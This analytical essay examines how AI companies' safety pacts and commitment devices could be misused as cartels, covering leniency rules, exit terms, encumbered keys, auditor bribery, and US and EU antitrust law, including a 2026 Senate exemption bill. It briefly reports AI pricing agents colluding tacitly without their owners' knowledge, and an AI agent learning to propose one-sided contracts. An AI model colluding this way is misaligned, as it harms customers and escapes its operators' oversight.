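Leniency programmes, which spare the first cartel member to confess, can uncover agreements that no screen detects. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices and the timing of passing on the costs of cleaner engines. Idowu and colleagues report that MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission gave smaller reductions to members that cooperated later.

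A safety device could have a leniency rule of its own. Suppose A and B have each staked $400 million on a pact that hides a cartel, and the first to prove the cartel exists gets its stake back plus $100 million of the other's. If both stay silent, each earns an extra $2,400 million over the next year. If B confesses first, A loses its stake and pays a fine of $3,000 million. A then does better by confessing if it thinks B is more than about 40 percent likely to confess. Without the fine, that threshold rises to about 82 percent, so a leniency rule in the device would have little effect unless the authorities also punished cartels heavily.

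Idowu and colleagues also describe Banerjee's proposal for pricing agents. An overseer guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but pays only if the others retaliate. This gives every seller a reason to cut first. In theory, prices return to the competitive level at once and the overseer never has to pay. The overseer would need price data, so this rule also belongs outside the safety device.

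Rewards for confessing create new ways to cheat. Companies might take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards, or falsely accuse a rival. In a safety pact, a company that wanted to resume racing could also claim that the pact had been a cartel all along. A confession should therefore not release anyone from the safety limit, or return the confessing company's stake, until an independent body has checked the evidence.

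Employees may be better informants than their companies, since they don't share the stake or most of the profit. The EU requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law, and experience in the United States suggests that paying informants a share of the fines can bring in many more good tips. But neither employees nor companies can report tacit collusion between pricing agents that they don't know about, so the authorities would still need screens and audits to find it.

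## Preventing side agreements that use the safety pact as leverage

Companies A and B could sign a safety pact that passes every check, then privately agree that if either charges less than $60, the other will leave the pact. The reviewer doesn't see this promise and the device doesn't enforce it, but a company that cuts its price below $60 now risks losing all the benefits of the pact. This is a side agreement, a deal made outside the device that uses the device, or the threat of leaving it, as leverage.

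### How one market can support collusion in another

Economists have studied this kind of leverage among companies that compete with each other in several markets. For example, an airline that cuts its fares on one route may face retaliation on every route it shares with the same rival. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) shows when competing in several markets makes collusion easier.

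The answer depends on how much the companies care about the future. Suppose A and B value $100 million in the next period at $45 million today, a discount factor of 0.45. That would be very impatient if a period were a month, but it is more plausible if a price cut takes a long time to discover and the companies expect new models to disrupt the market soon.

In the two-company market, a cartel member gains $225 million by undercutting for one period. If the cartel then collapses for good, the member earns $200 million less in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.45, those losses are worth $200 million × (0.45 + 0.45² + 0.45³ + …) = $200 million × 0.45 / 0.55, or about $164 million today. This is less than the $225 million gain, so the cartel fails. These are monthly amounts, but a longer period would scale them all equally and leave the comparison unchanged.

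Linking two identical markets would not help A and B sustain a cartel. Suppose they sell to both software companies and drug companies, and agree that undercutting in either market ends the cartel in both. A company that expects punishment in both markets might as well cheat in both. It gains $450 million and faces later losses worth about $327 million, so cheating still pays. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) reports that Bernheim and Whinston call this an "irrelevance result".

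Linking does help when one market has enforcement power to spare, meaning that a seller who cheated there would lose more than it gained. Thomas gives the example of two sellers of identical goods who split the monopoly profit. Undercutting doubles a seller's profit for one period and then ends it, so collusion holds only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5. In a second market, the sellers meet half as often, so collusion requires δ² ≥ 0.5, or δ of at least 0.707. If the sellers link the markets, they only have to satisfy the sum of the two conditions, δ + δ² ≥ 1, which requires δ of at least about 0.618. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.65 could therefore collude in both markets if they linked them, but only in the first if they didn't.

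### How valuable the safety pact has to be

A safety pact can take the place of the easier market. Suppose the pact is worth V million dollars a period to each company, and undercutting now ends both the cartel and the pact. The cartel holds if

0.818 × (200 + V) ≥ 225,

which is true once V reaches 75. A pact worth $75 million a period to each member can therefore support a cartel that would otherwise fail, although it contains no market term. With a discount factor of 0.5, a pact worth $25 million would be enough, and with 0.3 it would have to be worth $325 million. From about 0.53 upwards, the cartel holds without any help from the pact.

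The stake gives the pact its spare enforcement power. Without a stake, a company that undercut its rival would also break the safety limit. If racing gained it another $304 million, as in the example of the pact to skip research, it would gain $529 million in total and lose only $225 million later. With a large enough stake, racing is no longer profitable, so the cartel can use the pact's whole value as a threat. A device that enforces its safety term well therefore creates more leverage than one that enforces it badly.

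The pact to skip research was worth $64 million a month to each company. That is slightly too little to support the cartel at a discount factor of 0.45, but enough at 0.47. A pact that the companies believed would avert a disaster could be worth far more to them, and so give them more leverage.

### When the threat would work

The calculation assumes that the pact's value adds to the companies' profits, that the companies discover every price cut, and that they would carry out the threat to leave. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If A leaves the pact because B has cut its price, A also loses $75 million a period, so B may expect A to complain but stay.

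A's threat to leave the pact can be credible. In the race table, a company that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, scoring 3 instead of 1. So if each company expects the other to treat the pact as finished, neither gains by slowing down alone. But both would gain by signing a new pact right away, and if B expects that to happen, it has little to fear. A careful review process makes the threat stronger, because companies that have to wait six months for approval of a new pact cannot easily undo a decision to leave. A could also make a smaller threat that would do A less harm to carry out, such as refusing to approve an update that B needs.

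Imperfect information about prices makes the side agreement harder to sustain. If B can't tell whether it lost customers to a secret discount or to weak demand, it will sometimes leave the pact by mistake. Thomas describes two markets that each have a one-in-four chance of weak demand in any period. If the companies treat the markets separately, there is a 1/16 chance that collusion breaks down in both at once. If weak demand in either market ends collusion in both, the chance is 7/16.

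A safety pact with accurate audits resembles a market with perfect information, and Thomas found that linking such a market to a noisy one may not raise profits at all. If demand were weak a quarter of the time and the companies always blamed each other for it, the pact would last four periods on average. The companies might well decide that higher prices were not worth the risk of losing the pact. Publishing how much compute each company uses to serve customers would remove that risk, which is another reason to keep the figure private.

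*Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* finds that contact across markets always makes collusion easier for risk-averse companies, which value each extra dollar of profit less than the one before. Taxes, managers' incentives or difficulty in raising money can make companies value profit this way. Losing two sources of profit at once hurts them more than twice as much as losing one, so they gain from linking even identical markets.

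### Evidence from research agreements and airlines

The closest model to a safety pact concerns joint research. *R&D cooperation and product market competition* (Cabral, 2000) describes Martin's 1995 analysis of companies that sign an enforceable agreement on research spending while selling competing products. Martin found that the companies can collude on prices in more circumstances if a price cut also ends the research agreement.

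Cabral studied companies that can't observe each other's research effort and found more mixed results. In some cases, they charge less than the monopoly price until the research succeeds, because lower profits today make each company more eager to finish. An enforceable research contract would remove that reason to keep prices low, and prices would rise.

In other cases the companies deliberately slow their research to protect a cartel. Suppose an innovation triples demand, so that every company sells all it can produce. A price war is then little threat, and a member that cheats shortly before the innovation escapes most of its punishment. Slower research delays the innovation, so the threat of a price war deters cheating for longer. AI companies that are short of computing power could be in this position, and a cap on research might help their cartel even if no company threatened to leave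 the pact.

In *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, Sovinsky looked for evidence of collusion in American research joint ventures formed between 1986 and 2001. In 1993 the Justice Department made its leniency programme much more attractive, which made collusion riskier but did not change the benefits of shared research. After the reform, the probability of joining a venture fell by an average of 41 percent among computer and semiconductor manufacturers, 34 percent among telecommunications firms and 33 percent among petroleum refiners. The reform should have made no difference if companies joined only for the research.

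*Collusion through joint R&D* (2014) instead tested for a loss of market share, because companies that collude restrict their sales and should lose share to outsiders. According to Sovinsky, the study found that direct competitors did lose share on average after joining a venture together.

Neither test shows how the companies colluded. They may have threatened to end the research, or just used its meetings to discuss prices. However, Sovinsky cites a model by Lambertini, Poddar and Sasaki in which developing a product jointly can destabilize collusion.

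*Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* provides more direct evidence on contact across markets. It estimates that airlines that met on few routes did not cooperate on fares, while those that met on many coordinated almost perfectly. More contact increased cooperation only between airlines that started with little or moderate contact. A safety pact would therefore probably add the most leverage between companies that have few other dealings.

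### Removing the choice to leave

The pact supports the cartel only because a member can choose to end it after a price cut. If the pact continued regardless of prices, a company that undercut the others would lose none of the pact's benefits, however large they were. A designer should therefore look for every point at which members can choose whether to leave, renew or renegotiate.

The table shows how much the pact would have to be worth to each company to support the cartel under different exit rules, again with a discount factor of 0.45.

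| When a member may leave | Value needed ($ millions a period) |
|---|---|
| At once, for any reason | 75 |
| After one period's notice | 167 |
| After two periods' notice | 370 |
| Only after a safety event that has a 10 percent chance of occurring each period | 446 |
| Never by its own choice | No value is enough |

A notice period works by delaying the punishment. This cartel needs the pact only if the discount factor is below about 0.53, and in that range each extra period of notice at least nearly doubles the necessary value. But a period is the time it takes to detect and respond to a price cut, so a month's notice would do little if the companies took a year to detect undercutting.

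A fixed term without early exit has the same effect at the start of the term. If the pact runs for four periods, a company that undercuts in the first has three more periods before its rival can refuse to renew, so the pact would have to be worth $823 million a period to deter undercutting. In the last period before renewal, $75 million is enough again. A twelve-month expiry date is useful against faulty terms, but it also gives the members a yearly opportunity to punish each other by refusing to renew.

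Companies may not want to join a pact they cannot leave. Suppose a company thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the pact will be worth $75 million a period to it, and a 20 percent chance that an outsider will overtake the members, in which case the pact will cost it $300 million a period. If it can't leave, its expected gain is 0.8 × 75 − 0.2 × 300 = 0, so it has no reason to sign. If it could leave as soon as the outsider appeared, it would expect to gain about $60 million a period.

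Letting members leave only after a logged safety event would partly address this concern. The pact could list events such as an outside company passing a certain score on a capability test, or a member exceeding its limit, and an auditor would record when one occurred. Members would still have some leverage if each could choose whether to leave after an event, because A could stay if B had kept its prices high and leave if B had not. It would be better for the event to suspend the pact for everyone automatically. The drawback of restricting exit to listed events is that nobody can list every good reason for leaving in advance. A company might discover a flaw in the required safety test that made the pact dangerous, and have to wait for an outside body to agree before it could leave.

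Automatic renewal removes the yearly opportunity to punish. The pact would continue until an independent laboratory found that the limit was no longer necessary. Automatic renewal also protects a pact against accidents, since nobody has to file a renewal on time. But a limit that is too strict could then last for years at customers' expense. The pact to skip research cost customers $672 million a month. Companies would also be more reluctant to sign a pact with no end date than a one-year pact.

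A reasonable compromise is a pact that renews automatically, ends for everyone on listed events, and requires long notice from any member that leaves without giving a reason. An outside body, not the members, would still check the terms at each renewal and decide whether they pass. If it found a faulty term, it could correct that term while the rest of the pact stayed in force.

Renegotiation creates more one-sided leverage. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which one AI agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the benefit of cooperating. If A could refuse to renew except on its own terms, it could demand almost anything that cost B less than $75 million a period, such as giving up a group of customers. If a laboratory sets the limits by a published rule instead, A has nothing to bargain over.

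A could still use its decision to sign as leverage by refusing unless B raised its prices. But once the pact had started, A would have no way to punish B for lowering them again except by leaving, which it could do at any time by breaking the safety limit and forfeiting its stake. With a stake of $400 million, that would be an expensive way to punish a price cut, so B would be less likely to believe a threat to leave.

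### Contracts that control another contract's money

On an open blockchain, A and B could also add the missing price term by writing a second contract. The simplest version collects new deposits and uses its own price oracle. It would be an ordinary cartel contract that gains nothing from the safety pact.

A more troublesome version reuses the stake in the safety pact. Suppose each company joins the pact through an account that the second contract controls. At the end of the term, the safety pact correctly returns $400 million to A's account, but the second contract releases the money to A only if A has kept its price at $60. The pact's designer might have allowed a very large stake because the pact has no price data and would never take a stake for a price cut. The second contract lets the cartel use that stake as the penalty it needs for price cuts.

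The device could refuse accounts that belong to other contracts and accept only ordinary ones, whose owners approve each transaction with a secret key. But the owner of an ordinary account may not be free to use it, and this restriction isn't visible from outside. *Complete Knowledge*, by Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, calls a key encumbered if its apparent owner can use it only under certain conditions and never learns the key itself. The key might be inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. Or several computers might each hold part of the key and sign together.

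Kelkar and colleagues illustrate the danger with an election. Alice puts her voting key in a sealed program that will sign a ballot only for Bob, then sells that restriction to someone who wants Bob to win. The buyer knows Alice can't vote for anyone else. She can still use the key for everything else, such as spending her own cryptocurrency, so she gives up very little. A company could restrict its account in the safety pact in the same way.

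Researchers have built working versions of such arrangements. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) studies decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), groups that make decisions by voting and carry them out with smart contracts. A Dark DAO, as originally defined, is "a decentralized cartel that buys on-chain votes opaquely". It pays its members only if they vote as directed, and hides who they are. The paper presents the first practical prototype of a Dark DAO, which uses sealed processors, and a version that is easier to use but less confidential.

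They did not consider Dark DAOs a current threat, because voting power in today's DAOs is still concentrated, but they expected the danger to grow as voting power spread among more people. Buying an election from thousands of small voters requires large-scale bribery. The need to bribe so many people wouldn't protect a safety pact, since its few members would only have to bind each other.

*Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) went further with a wallet that can privately attach outside rules to the keys it holds. The wallet undermines assets that issuers meant to be locked or non-transferable. A stake is a locked asset, so the wallet could harm the safety pact as well as customers. If A could secretly sell its claim to the returned stake, the buyer would bear the loss when A broke the limit, and the stake would no longer deter A.

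### Proving that a key is free of conditions

The proposed defence is a proof of complete knowledge. An ordinary cryptographic proof can show that someone is able to use a key, but Alice and her sealed program could produce one together without Alice ever learning the key. Kelkar and colleagues designed proofs that nobody can produce without exposing the key to some person or organisation. One version relies on a sealed program that gives the key to its user and certifies that it has done so. Another uses a machine built for mining Bitcoin:

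1. The device sends the company a random challenge and gives it a few seconds to solve a puzzle.
2. Solving the puzzle takes an enormous number of guesses, and each guess includes a calculation made with the secret key.
3. Only a mining machine is fast enough. These machines accept only unencrypted input, so whoever operates one can record the guesses.
4. The company sends the device one successful guess, which doesn't reveal the key. But the operator has seen many guesses, and can work out the key from two suitable ones.

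A top mining machine makes guesses over a million times faster than an ordinary processor. Kelkar and colleagues calculated that eight rounds with a modern machine, or twelve with a cheap outdated one, would defeat a cheat with 10,000 processors. They also built a version that an Ethereum smart contract can check, and each check cost about $118 at October 2023 prices. A company would need only one check per account, because a key that someone has seen can't be made secret again.

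*SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) may have removed the need for mining machines. Its proof makes the company perform calculations one after another, which is especially slow for several computers that each hold part of a key and must communicate at every step. The proof therefore needs far fewer calculations, and honest users might be able to run it on standard hardware. A memory-intensive variant protects better against sealed processors.

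As Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge, these proofs show that someone knows the whole key, but not that the right person does. If an outside firm operated the mining machine, that firm might learn A's key while A did not. Few voters would risk this, because a stranger with the key could take their money. A cartel might accept the risk if its members all relied on the same trustee, but it would then depend on a person who could steal from them or confess, which the smart contract was supposed to avoid.

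The defence also makes the stake easier to steal. A company would sensibly split the key to a $400 million stake among several officers, so that no single thief could take the money. But to make the proof, it would have to assemble the whole key on one machine, where the operator could copy it.

For a pact among a few large companies, it would be simpler to keep the stakes off the blockchain. A bank could hold each stake in the company's legal name and pay it back only to that company. A company might still promise to hand over the money if it cut its prices, but no program could force it to pay, and no court would enforce the promise. The companies would have to trust the bank, but they already have to trust an auditor.

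### Bribing the people who decide

Taking decisions away from the companies gives more power to auditors and laboratories, and a cartel could try to bribe them. If only a logged safety event can end the pact, A and B could pay the auditor to log a false one whenever either of them cuts its price. The cartel earns each company an extra $200 million a month, so they could afford a large bribe.

Sun and colleagues argue that collusion remains a risk in real commitment systems because a mediator can profit by taking bribes. Research on cooperative AI often assumes that the mediator coordinating the agents is trustworthy. In their example, a traffic light randomly tells one of two drivers to go first. Under the original rules, a driver expects a score of about 4.3. If the light always favoured that driver, the score would be 7, so the driver could pay the mediator 2 and still keep 5. The other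 driver could not prove collusion from a single signal, because a light following the original rules would sometimes give the same one.

A false safety event would be easier to expose than a biased traffic light if the auditor has to publish evidence that other experts can check. Requiring two auditors to agree, and choosing them at random from a larger group, would also make bribery harder. Decisions that rest mainly on judgement, such as whether a limit is still necessary, are the riskiest because a bribed expert could defend either answer.

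Sun and colleagues also doubt that identity checks can prevent collusion, since one AI agent can easily pose as many agents. This is less of a problem for a safety pact, whose members are a few companies with offices and data centres that an auditor can visit. Sun and colleagues argue from examples and do not measure how often collusion happens, but the examples come from blockchain systems where people and programs compete for large sums.

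The paper describes two ways to make commitments reliable, and both have drawbacks. The first, cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly, can make an AI model 10 to 20 times slower. Most real systems therefore use the second, which is to monitor users and penalize those who cheat. This works badly when cheating once can bring a huge gain. A company that thought it was about to win the race to much more powerful AI would be in that position.

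### Leverage that the design cannot remove

A designer can take away the members' discretion over leaving and renewing, and can stop other contracts from controlling their stakes. But A and B could still form a cartel without using the safety pact, or find leverage elsewhere. For example, if A rented computing power from B, B could threaten to cancel the lease whenever A cut its prices.

The safety device cannot control what companies agree to in a lease, a private contract or a conversation over dinner. To prevent side agreements there, someone would need the power to search the companies' records, question their staff and impose penalties. In a talk published by Network Law Review, Schrepel advises competition authorities to start by examining prices and raiding company premises, because outsiders who scan a blockchain see only payments between pseudonymous users.

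## Backing the technical limits with competition law

Competition authorities can search firms and punish them, which a safety device cannot do. But the laws that give them these powers may also forbid the safety pact, since it is an agreement between competitors to hold back their products. A legislature that wants to allow safety pacts has to word the exemption so that a cartel cannot use it, which is the same problem the device's designer faces.

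### What US and EU law forbid

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harm. But some agreements, including those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without considering any justification (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A pause in AI development could well count as a limit on output, because the companies agree to stop developing and releasing products.

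The legal risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer pause work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and that other developers then pause work on similar models. As Felstead points out, this carries little legal risk if each company decides for itself, since Section 1 requires an agreement. A formal pact between the companies is the riskiest version. The companies could instead sign separate contracts with one auditor who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. That would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work.

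A commitment device's verification and penalties make a pact reliable, but they also help to prove that an agreement exists. Prosecutors usually have to infer a cartel from evidence such as phone calls and hotel bookings. If the cartel used a commitment device, they could read its terms in the code.

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Point (b) gives the example of agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". The European Commission relied on this point against the carmakers that agreed not to compete on cleaner exhaust. A cap on capabilities research limits technical development just as clearly.

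Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable.
- It does not let the companies eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

A pact among the four leading AI companies would have the most trouble meeting the last condition, and would be more likely to meet it if the companies stayed free to compete on price and service. A safety pact would also largely benefit people who are not customers. The Commission's 2023 guidelines count such wider benefits only if the people who receive them overlap substantially with the customers in the market. The companies could argue that the two groups do overlap, since an AI disaster would harm their customers along with everyone else.

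### The engineers who argued that competition was dangerous

The main obstacle in US law is the 1978 Supreme Court decision *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work, and badly designed structures would endanger the public.

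The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so a defendant could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. In a passage Felstead quotes, the Court called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law.

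The case for pacing AI is uncomfortably similar to the case for the engineers' ban, since both hold that competition leads companies to neglect safety. But the ban covered simple and complicated projects alike, while a research cap could target a specific danger. Felstead also suggests that a court might be more lenient because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who weren't the companies' customers. No court has accepted that distinction, so a company's lawyers have to consider what happens if a court rejects it.

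In the United States, customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses. In the earlier example of a pact to skip research, the two companies together gained $128 million a month and customers lost $672 million. If a court measured the loss this way, the companies would owe $2,016 million for each month of the pact. Their expected damages would exceed their profit if their chance of losing in court were above about 6 percent.

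EU courts have sometimes been more flexible. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice let the Dutch bar ban partnerships between lawyers and accountants, because the bar could reasonably consider the ban necessary for the proper practice of law. But in its 2023 European Super League ruling, the Court held that this reasoning does not apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition. The Commission had put the carmakers' agreement in that category.

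### Void contracts that keep running

Under Article 101(2), a prohibited agreement is void, and US courts will not enforce a cartel agreement either. But as Schrepel warned, a smart contract executes without a court's help. If a judge declared A and B's pact void and A then exceeded its research cap, the program would still take A's stake.

The law has to act on people instead. A judge can order A and B to end the pact and order whoever received A's stake to return it. Neither order achieves much if nobody can alter the contract or recover the stake. A device that its members can use lawfully therefore needs someone who can carry out a court order. The emergency key described earlier, which can suspend a pact and return the stakes but cannot change a term, would be enough. Forfeited stakes should also go to a body that a court can identify and reach.

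### A bill that exempts one purpose

In July 2026 two US senators, the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks, introduced a bill to exempt some AI safety agreements from antitrust law. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, numbered S. 5105, covers six kinds of risk:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals or misuses AI in a way that threatens national security. This includes distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of someone else's.
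- AI substantially helps someone develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure.
- People lose much of their ability to oversee, control or switch off an AI system.
- AI improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these.
- Someone gains unauthorised access to AI, with similar dangers.

Section 3(a)(1) lets companies share information about these risks and help each other deal with them. Section 3(a)(2) lets them agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI. Both exemptions apply only to actions with an "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risks, so the bill is an attempt to write purpose limitation into competition law. Several of its rules have close counterparts in the GDPR.

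| GDPR | Senate bill |
|---|---|
| An organisation must specify its purpose when it collects data | Companies must tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they are addressing and what they will restrict, before a delay or limit begins |
| It may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose | A company that receives information or help must use it for a security purpose and have reasonable internal controls on other uses |
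| It must be able to demonstrate that it complies | A company must prove that it acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose |
| People can ask to see the data it holds about them | The government must keep the notices secret |

The bill is stricter than the GDPR in that it has no test for compatible purposes and no exception for consent, so the members of a pact cannot widen its purpose by agreeing among themselves.

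"Exclusive" is a little looser than it sounds, because the U.S. Senate bill accepts an action if no more than "an insubstantial part" of it is for other purposes. The bill gives no figure for "insubstantial". If A and B delayed their models for six months to run tests that took four, a third of the delay would serve no safety purpose, and a judge would find it hard to call that insubstantial. The definition is harder to apply when the whole delay both reduces risk and raises profit. The judge would then have to decide, probably from the companies' emails, whether they wanted the profit or merely expected it.

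The burden of proof helps customers, so if the evidence is evenly balanced, the companies lose the exemption. But companies with honest motives keep it however large their customers' losses are, because the bill does not require anyone to weigh those losses against the harm the pact prevents. Article 101(3) comes closer to requiring this, since consumers must receive a fair share of the benefits and the restrictions must be indispensable.

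The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction against antitrust violations. If the companies had proved their purpose, the government would have to show that their pact was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. A pause could increase those risks if it let a less careful developer take the lead.

The written notice does not require the department's approval and starts no waiting period. Companies planning a large merger generally have to wait 30 days after notifying the US authorities, but the members of a safety pact could begin it the same day they send their notice. They would not have to include an expiry date, evidence that the limit was needed, or a promise to report results. A pact written on the restricted form would specify at least the limit, the auditor and the expiry date.

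Secrecy makes sense because a notice might describe a weakness that hackers could exploit. But customers, who can still sue over conduct outside the exemption, can hardly do so if they don't know that a pact exists. The government could instead publish the names of the members, the limit and its end date, and withhold the description of the danger. The bill doesn't prevent the companies from publishing these details themselves. The bill lets the department use the notices only to seek injunctions, which on its face would stop prosecutors from using a notice as evidence in a criminal case.

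### The missing ban on price-fixing

Section 3(d)(1) of the U.S. Senate bill guards against cartels by ruling out price-fixing, dividing a market, monopolising, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information. But it applies only to section 3(a)(1), on sharing information and assistance, and not to section 3(a)(2), on agreements to delay or limit AI.

The bill does not explain the difference, but the drafters probably limited the safeguard so that it would not cancel the exemption for the delays they meant to allow. Without that limit, if four companies agreed not to release a model, a plaintiff could call that a boycott of the customers who want it, or an attempt to monopolise the market for existing models.

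A plain agreement on prices would still be illegal, since section 3(a)(2) covers only delays and limits. But those include limits on "deployment" and "use". A cap of 30 million subscribers per company is a limit on use, and in the two-company market it raised the price from $40 to $60. The pair of limits that sent drug companies to B and software companies to A would be limits on development. The exclusive-purpose test would be the only barrier to either, and the members would likely claim that the limits were for safety.

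Congress could close most of this gap with two changes. It could apply the safeguard to both kinds of agreement, and it could add that a delay or limit described in the notice does not breach the safeguard just because it keeps a model off the market. Agreements on the price of existing models, who may buy them or how many subscriptions to sell would then stay illegal, whatever their purpose. A commitment device whose form has no fields for prices, buyers or subscription numbers already follows this rule.

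### The cybersecurity law behind the bill

The Senate bill follows the approach of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Before that law, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, companies hesitated to warn competitors about cyberattacks because their lawyers worried about antitrust. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that antitrust law should not impede legitimate sharing. Some uncertainty remained, and Congress passed the act in December 2015. Under it, companies do not violate antitrust law when they share certain information about cyber threats, or help each other against them, for cybersecurity purposes.

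This precedent supports only the half of the Senate bill that covers information sharing. The 2015 act lets competitors exchange warnings, after which they still compete as hard as before, but it does not let them agree to delay their products. Throughout the act, it bans price-fixing and market division, as well as exchanges of customer lists and of information about future competitive planning. The Senate bill's list of prohibitions omits those two kinds of exchange. Companies can hardly agree on a delay without discussing future plans, but the omission also applies to ordinary information sharing, where it is harder to justify.

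Such permission can also lapse, as the 2015 act did at the end of September 2025. Congress revived the act that November until the end of January 2026, then extended it until the end of September 2026. If a safety pact depends on a temporary exemption, the device should suspend the pact for every member when the exemption lapses. Otherwise it would keep penalising companies for breaking an agreement that had become illegal.

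### The slowdown reaches court

The legal question became urgent in September 2026, when Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be legally challenging and would need government support. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

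On 18 September four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an injunction. According to Stan, the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, not leaked documents or secret witnesses. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They cite Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as a sign of intent.

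*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) gives this theory some support. A cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and demanded higher ticket prices for their films. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without direct evidence that the distributors had agreed with each other, because each knew that the plan needed the others' participation and went along with it.

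The AI companies can reply that each merely announced its own policy. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint has needed facts that make an agreement plausible, because competitors often act alike without one. Lehane's statement is more damaging than the essays because it describes joint work, but companies can work together on testing without agreeing to slow down. US law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a favourable law, so asking for a waiver is not in itself an offence. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

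If the companies had used a commitment device, they could not have denied making an agreement, and the dispute would have been about what they agreed and why. A restricted device would help them show what they agreed, because its code would contain a research cap and nothing about prices. Under *Professional Engineers*, however, that might not be enough to avoid liability. Without legal backing, a company may face less legal risk from a vague public statement than from a precise, enforceable pact, although the vague statement does much less for safety.

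The companies' request for an exemption has made little headway with the government. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", business slang for building barriers to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill. There were no reports by early December that this provision or S. 5105 had become law.

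The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed an exemption, and the most common answer was that agency guidance would be useful instead. At least one expert would accept an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and did not say how many experts answered, though one might have expected a panel it chose to favour an exemption more than this one did.

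### The case for an exemption

Speed and certainty are the best arguments for a statute. The Just Security article, whose authors' institute advised the bill's sponsors, points out that researchers may discover a danger that affects several companies' models and need to act before hostile users find it. A lawyer can't clear every conversation in time. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, have been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and have not discussed how to counter it. The forum's director told Congress that distillation had helped reduce the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

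Some useful actions also require companies to act together. An executive order asks for a voluntary 30-day government review before a new frontier model's release. Companies willing to allow more time might still refuse to do so alone, because their rivals would release first. If they agreed to wait, only a statute could protect the agreement from private lawsuits and claims under state law.

Opponents on the Chamber's panel replied that technology might soon make Congress's rules obsolete, and that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests a narrower change to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which currently excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could allow such restrictions when a specific danger triggers them, under a transparent, time-limited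 process. The act already subjects joint research projects to the rule of reason and, if they notify the government, limits damages to customers' actual losses. Without triple damages, the expected cost of the pact to skip research would exceed the companies' gain only if their chance of losing were above about 19 percent, rather than 6 percent. The act also requires the government to publish a notice of each project, which would avoid the secrecy of the Senate bill.

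Under the bill, a restricted device would be evidence that the companies' purpose was exclusive. A data feed limited to the research share would also count as an internal control on other uses. How much this evidence is worth depends on who else would choose such a device. Suppose a judge starts with a 40 percent belief that a pact is exclusively for safety, and thinks that 80 percent of honest groups would use a restricted device but only 30 percent of groups with a market motive. Learning that the pact uses one raises the judge's belief to

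(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 64 percent,

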